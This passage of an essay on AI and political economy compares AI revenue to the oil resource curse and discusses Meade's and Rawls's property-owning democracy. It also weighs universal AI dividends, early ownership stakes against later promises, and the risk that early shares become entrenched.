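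Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis had no comparison group. Oil producers became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so much faster. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

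The estimated effect is modest and depends on when Andersen and Ross assume the change began. In one version of their model, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. By their rough calculation, oil explains about 4.5% of the variation over time in the scores of authoritarian oil producers. They believe nationalisation caused the change but say they cannot prove it.

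They also note that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on existing democracies, which is reassuring for the United States. Drago and Laine cite a similar study, by Masi and Ricciuti, in which countries that were fairly democratic when they discovered oil escaped the damage. Norway is the best-known example.

The timing of the resource curse is less reassuring for public funds, because the harm appeared once governments collected the revenue themselves. A government that financed most of its budget from a huge AI fund could face a similar risk. Some development economists have suggested that oil states pay the money to citizens and then tax it back, so that people have a reason to watch how the government spends it. Drago and Laine propose something similar for AI agents that work for individuals, where the state would tax the person's income and not the agent's activity.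 But citizens taxed on a government dividend would have less leverage than workers, who can withhold their labour in protest, because the government can deduct the tax before it pays them.

#### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Autocracies with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

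Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970, and he spent heavily on public services. Omanis received a large share of oil's benefits but had very little say in government. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would have the same effect with AI, because better surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt hopeless. A ruler could also withdraw the benefits once the threat had passed.

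### How far does AI resemble oil?

Oil and AI both need huge investments and employ few people relative to their revenue, and a state can tax both at a small number of sites. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, calls AI a "productive rentier asset", which lets its owners collect income from other people's use of it. He argues that AI's effect on graduates' jobs depends on who takes the returns as well as what the technology can do.

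AI could be worse for citizens than oil. An oil state still needs teachers, clerks and soldiers, and AGI might replace all of them. Rulers such as Saudi Arabia's crown prince also have a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, because oil runs out, while AI would give a government no such deadline.

The comparison with oil is too gloomy in other ways. A cheap AI model can help a villager read a contract or find corruption in a ministry's accounts, which oil can't do. AI also depends on suppliers in many countries, so a ruler who seized a data centre might soon lack the chips to keep it competitive. And the leading AI companies developed in a democracy with established courts and opposition parties, and the evidence on oil gives little reason to expect that kind of democracy to collapse. The biggest uncertainty is whether those institutions would still work if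 nobody in them depended on ordinary people, which hasn't happened in any oil state.

### The case for a property-owning democracy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade worried about a future in which a few people owned highly automated industries and most others competed for poorly paid work as servants. A welfare state could tax the owners and support everybody else, but it would leave the ownership of wealth very unequal. Meade thought property gave people security, independence and bargaining strength that income alone did not. He wanted to spread ownership by taxing large inheritances and helping people with little wealth to save. He also wanted the state to own some of the capital and use the profits for the public.

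The philosopher John Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from Meade and argued for the idea on more political grounds. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he objected that a welfare state lets a small class keep nearly all productive property, and that this class can then dominate the economy and, indirectly, politics. A property-owning democracy would spread wealth and skills at the beginning of each period, instead of compensating people who end up with less, so that citizens could deal with one another as equals.

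Rawls counted education and trained skills among the assets that should be widely spread among citizens. AGI could make most of those skills worthless in the labour market. Financial property would have to make up for that loss, so citizens would need a much larger stake than Rawls had in mind. Education would still help them judge what their government was doing.

Political spending illustrates his point about concentration. If ten million people each received $10,000 a year from AI shares and gave 1% of it to a campaign for stricter AI laws, they would raise $1 billion. They could hire lawyers, pay researchers and run advertisements without asking an employer or a ministry for money. But one founder worth $100 billion could match them by giving 1% of his fortune. A guaranteed income would let people organise, but it would not make them his political equals unless it also reduced the gap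 in wealth.

Widerquist (2006), in *Property and the Power to Say No*, argues for basic income on the grounds that people are free only if they have enough to live on without working for somebody else. After AGI, a dividend could still give people that independence, and more time for politics. But neither a dividend nor an allotment of compute would give them much bargaining power over employers who no longer needed them.

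A universal dividend would also give a huge number of voters a direct interest in defending it. Benefits that go only to the poor depend on the sympathy of people who don't receive them, while nearly every family would notice a cut in a dividend. Alaska's experience is mixed. Politicians left its dividend formula alone for more than thirty years, then cut the payment when oil revenue fell.

Citizens' shares might have further protection if they belonged to the same legal class as those of rich investors. A government that cancelled a cleaner's shares in a chipmaker would alarm the pension funds, foreign governments and billionaires who held identical ones. If her shares belonged to a special "citizen" class, the government could cancel them without affecting anyone else's. This is a good reason to be careful about creating new share classes, even when they carry useful rights.

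### Courts, elections and armed force

All of these arguments rely on institutions that an owner can't supply for herself.

| Claim | Courts | Elections | Armed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely held property stops a few owners from dominating politics | Enforce small holdings as firmly as large ones | Give voters the final say over the richest donors | Obeys the elected government |
| Owners can pay to organise | Protect donations, meetings and protest | Allow new parties and candidates to compete | Leaves peaceful opponents alone |
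| A universal dividend creates voters who defend it | Stop officials from withholding payments from critics | Remove governments that break their promises | Accepts the result when a government loses |

Rawls was describing a society that already had a just constitution, so he could take most of the last column for granted. Drago and Laine can't, because they expect AI to weaken the people's control over the state. They worry that a president with fast AI systems could act before a court or legislature could respond, and they recommend making courts and legislatures faster. If a government could cancel ten million dividends in a morning, a ruling against the cancellation two years later would come too late for many recipients.

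Widely held property would still make these institutions less likely to decline. People can spend their dividends on newspaper subscriptions, and a newspaper with a million small subscribers is harder to silence than one that depends on a single wealthy owner. Ownership seems better suited to keeping a democracy working than to rescuing people after it has failed. By then they would need some control over the army and police, which shares in an AI company don't provide.

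### Would early stakes last longer than promises?

A promise to pay people after AGI is weak because payment would fall due when they had the least power to demand it. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) calls for a renegotiated social contract that includes universal AI dividends. Workers would have much less to offer in that negotiation once employers and governments no longer needed them. Drago and Laine therefore want people to acquire a stake in the AI economy before their work loses its value. They cite Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who argue that measures taken before AGI are better than redistribution after it.

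The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a similar explanation for the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe. Rulers who feared revolution could promise to help the poor, but the poor knew that the promise might lapse once the threat of revolt had passed. Giving them the vote made the promise more credible because they could use it to defend the help later. If this is right, people negotiating over AI today should ask for votes, board seats or vetoes along with the money, while they still have something to bargain with. The comparison is imperfect because employers still needed those workers after they won the vote.

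A stake granted early would be harder to cancel than a payment. Its owners would have years of dividends to pay lawyers, and courts would have time to settle disputed points while ordinary people still had influence. But the reward for seizing the stake would also grow. If AI companies rose tenfold in value, the $7 trillion fund in Sanders's plan would be worth $70 trillion.

People might also accept too little, because a company that gave the public 5% today could make voters less interested in demanding more. A later promise of half the company would be worth more on average than a guaranteed 5% only if it had better than a one-in-ten chance of being kept. Many people would reasonably prefer the guaranteed 5%, but at the values used earlier that is $100 a year each, even if every leading company took part.

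Nobody knows how long people will keep their bargaining power. The New Republic argues that AI is removing workers' roles before they can form the shared identity that earlier unions relied on. It describes a software engineer who now mostly reviews what AI agents write and seems proud of it. If this engineer is typical, workers could lose the chance to organise long before wages collapse.

Altman has become more relaxed about the pace of disruption from AI. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he admits that he expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but companies have taken longer than he assumed to change their software, budgets and procedures. He also fears that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, and says that people should "deeply control the future". A slower transition would give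 people more time to secure that control, although it might also make doing so seem less urgent.

Drago and Laine would try to lengthen the period in which workers still matter economically by favouring AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. They don't claim that this period could last for ever. A few extra years would let more people build up savings and businesses, and would allow at least one more legislative election before the period ended.

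### Could early shares become too permanent?

The features that protected an early stake would also make a bad one hard to correct. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that the distribution of wealth could become fixed when AGI arrives. Nobody could get rich by working or founding a company, and equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return on their investments. A family that started with 1,000 times as much as another would therefore still have 1,000 times as much a century later. The differences in saving described earlier would change that ratio, and could easily increase it.

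Shocks such as wars and revolutions have sometimes broken up old fortunes. Trammell and Patel suggest that these shocks could disappear if AI made the world more stable or gave people more control over their wealth after death. A mistake in the first distribution of shares might then last much longer. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of one of Drago and Laine's chapters, also warns that AI could make existing powers "more effective and entrenched".

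Later generations might reject several parts of today's proposals. They might think it unfair that Americans received shares and Nigerians did not, or want to close a company whose profits paid everybody's dividend. They might also decide that some AI systems deserve property of their own, which Drago and Laine's ban would forbid. To change a constitutional guarantee written in 2027, they would have to persuade a very large majority, including people who benefited from the old rules.

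Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next, and suggested in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. An AI fund that expired on that schedule would be easy to revise, but it would come up for renewal in the 2040s, when its recipients might have no bargaining power left. A hostile government could then end the fund by not renewing it.

A constitution could instead protect a minimum, such as an equal share and an equal vote for every citizen, and leave the choice of investments and the size of the payment to ordinary law. Even the minimum would need careful wording. A rule against cutting the payment without the recipients' consent would guard against a hostile government, but it could also let the people who received shares in 2027 exclude everyone born later, as Alaska Native shareholders can. Giving each new citizen a share automatically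 would take that decision away from existing shareholders.
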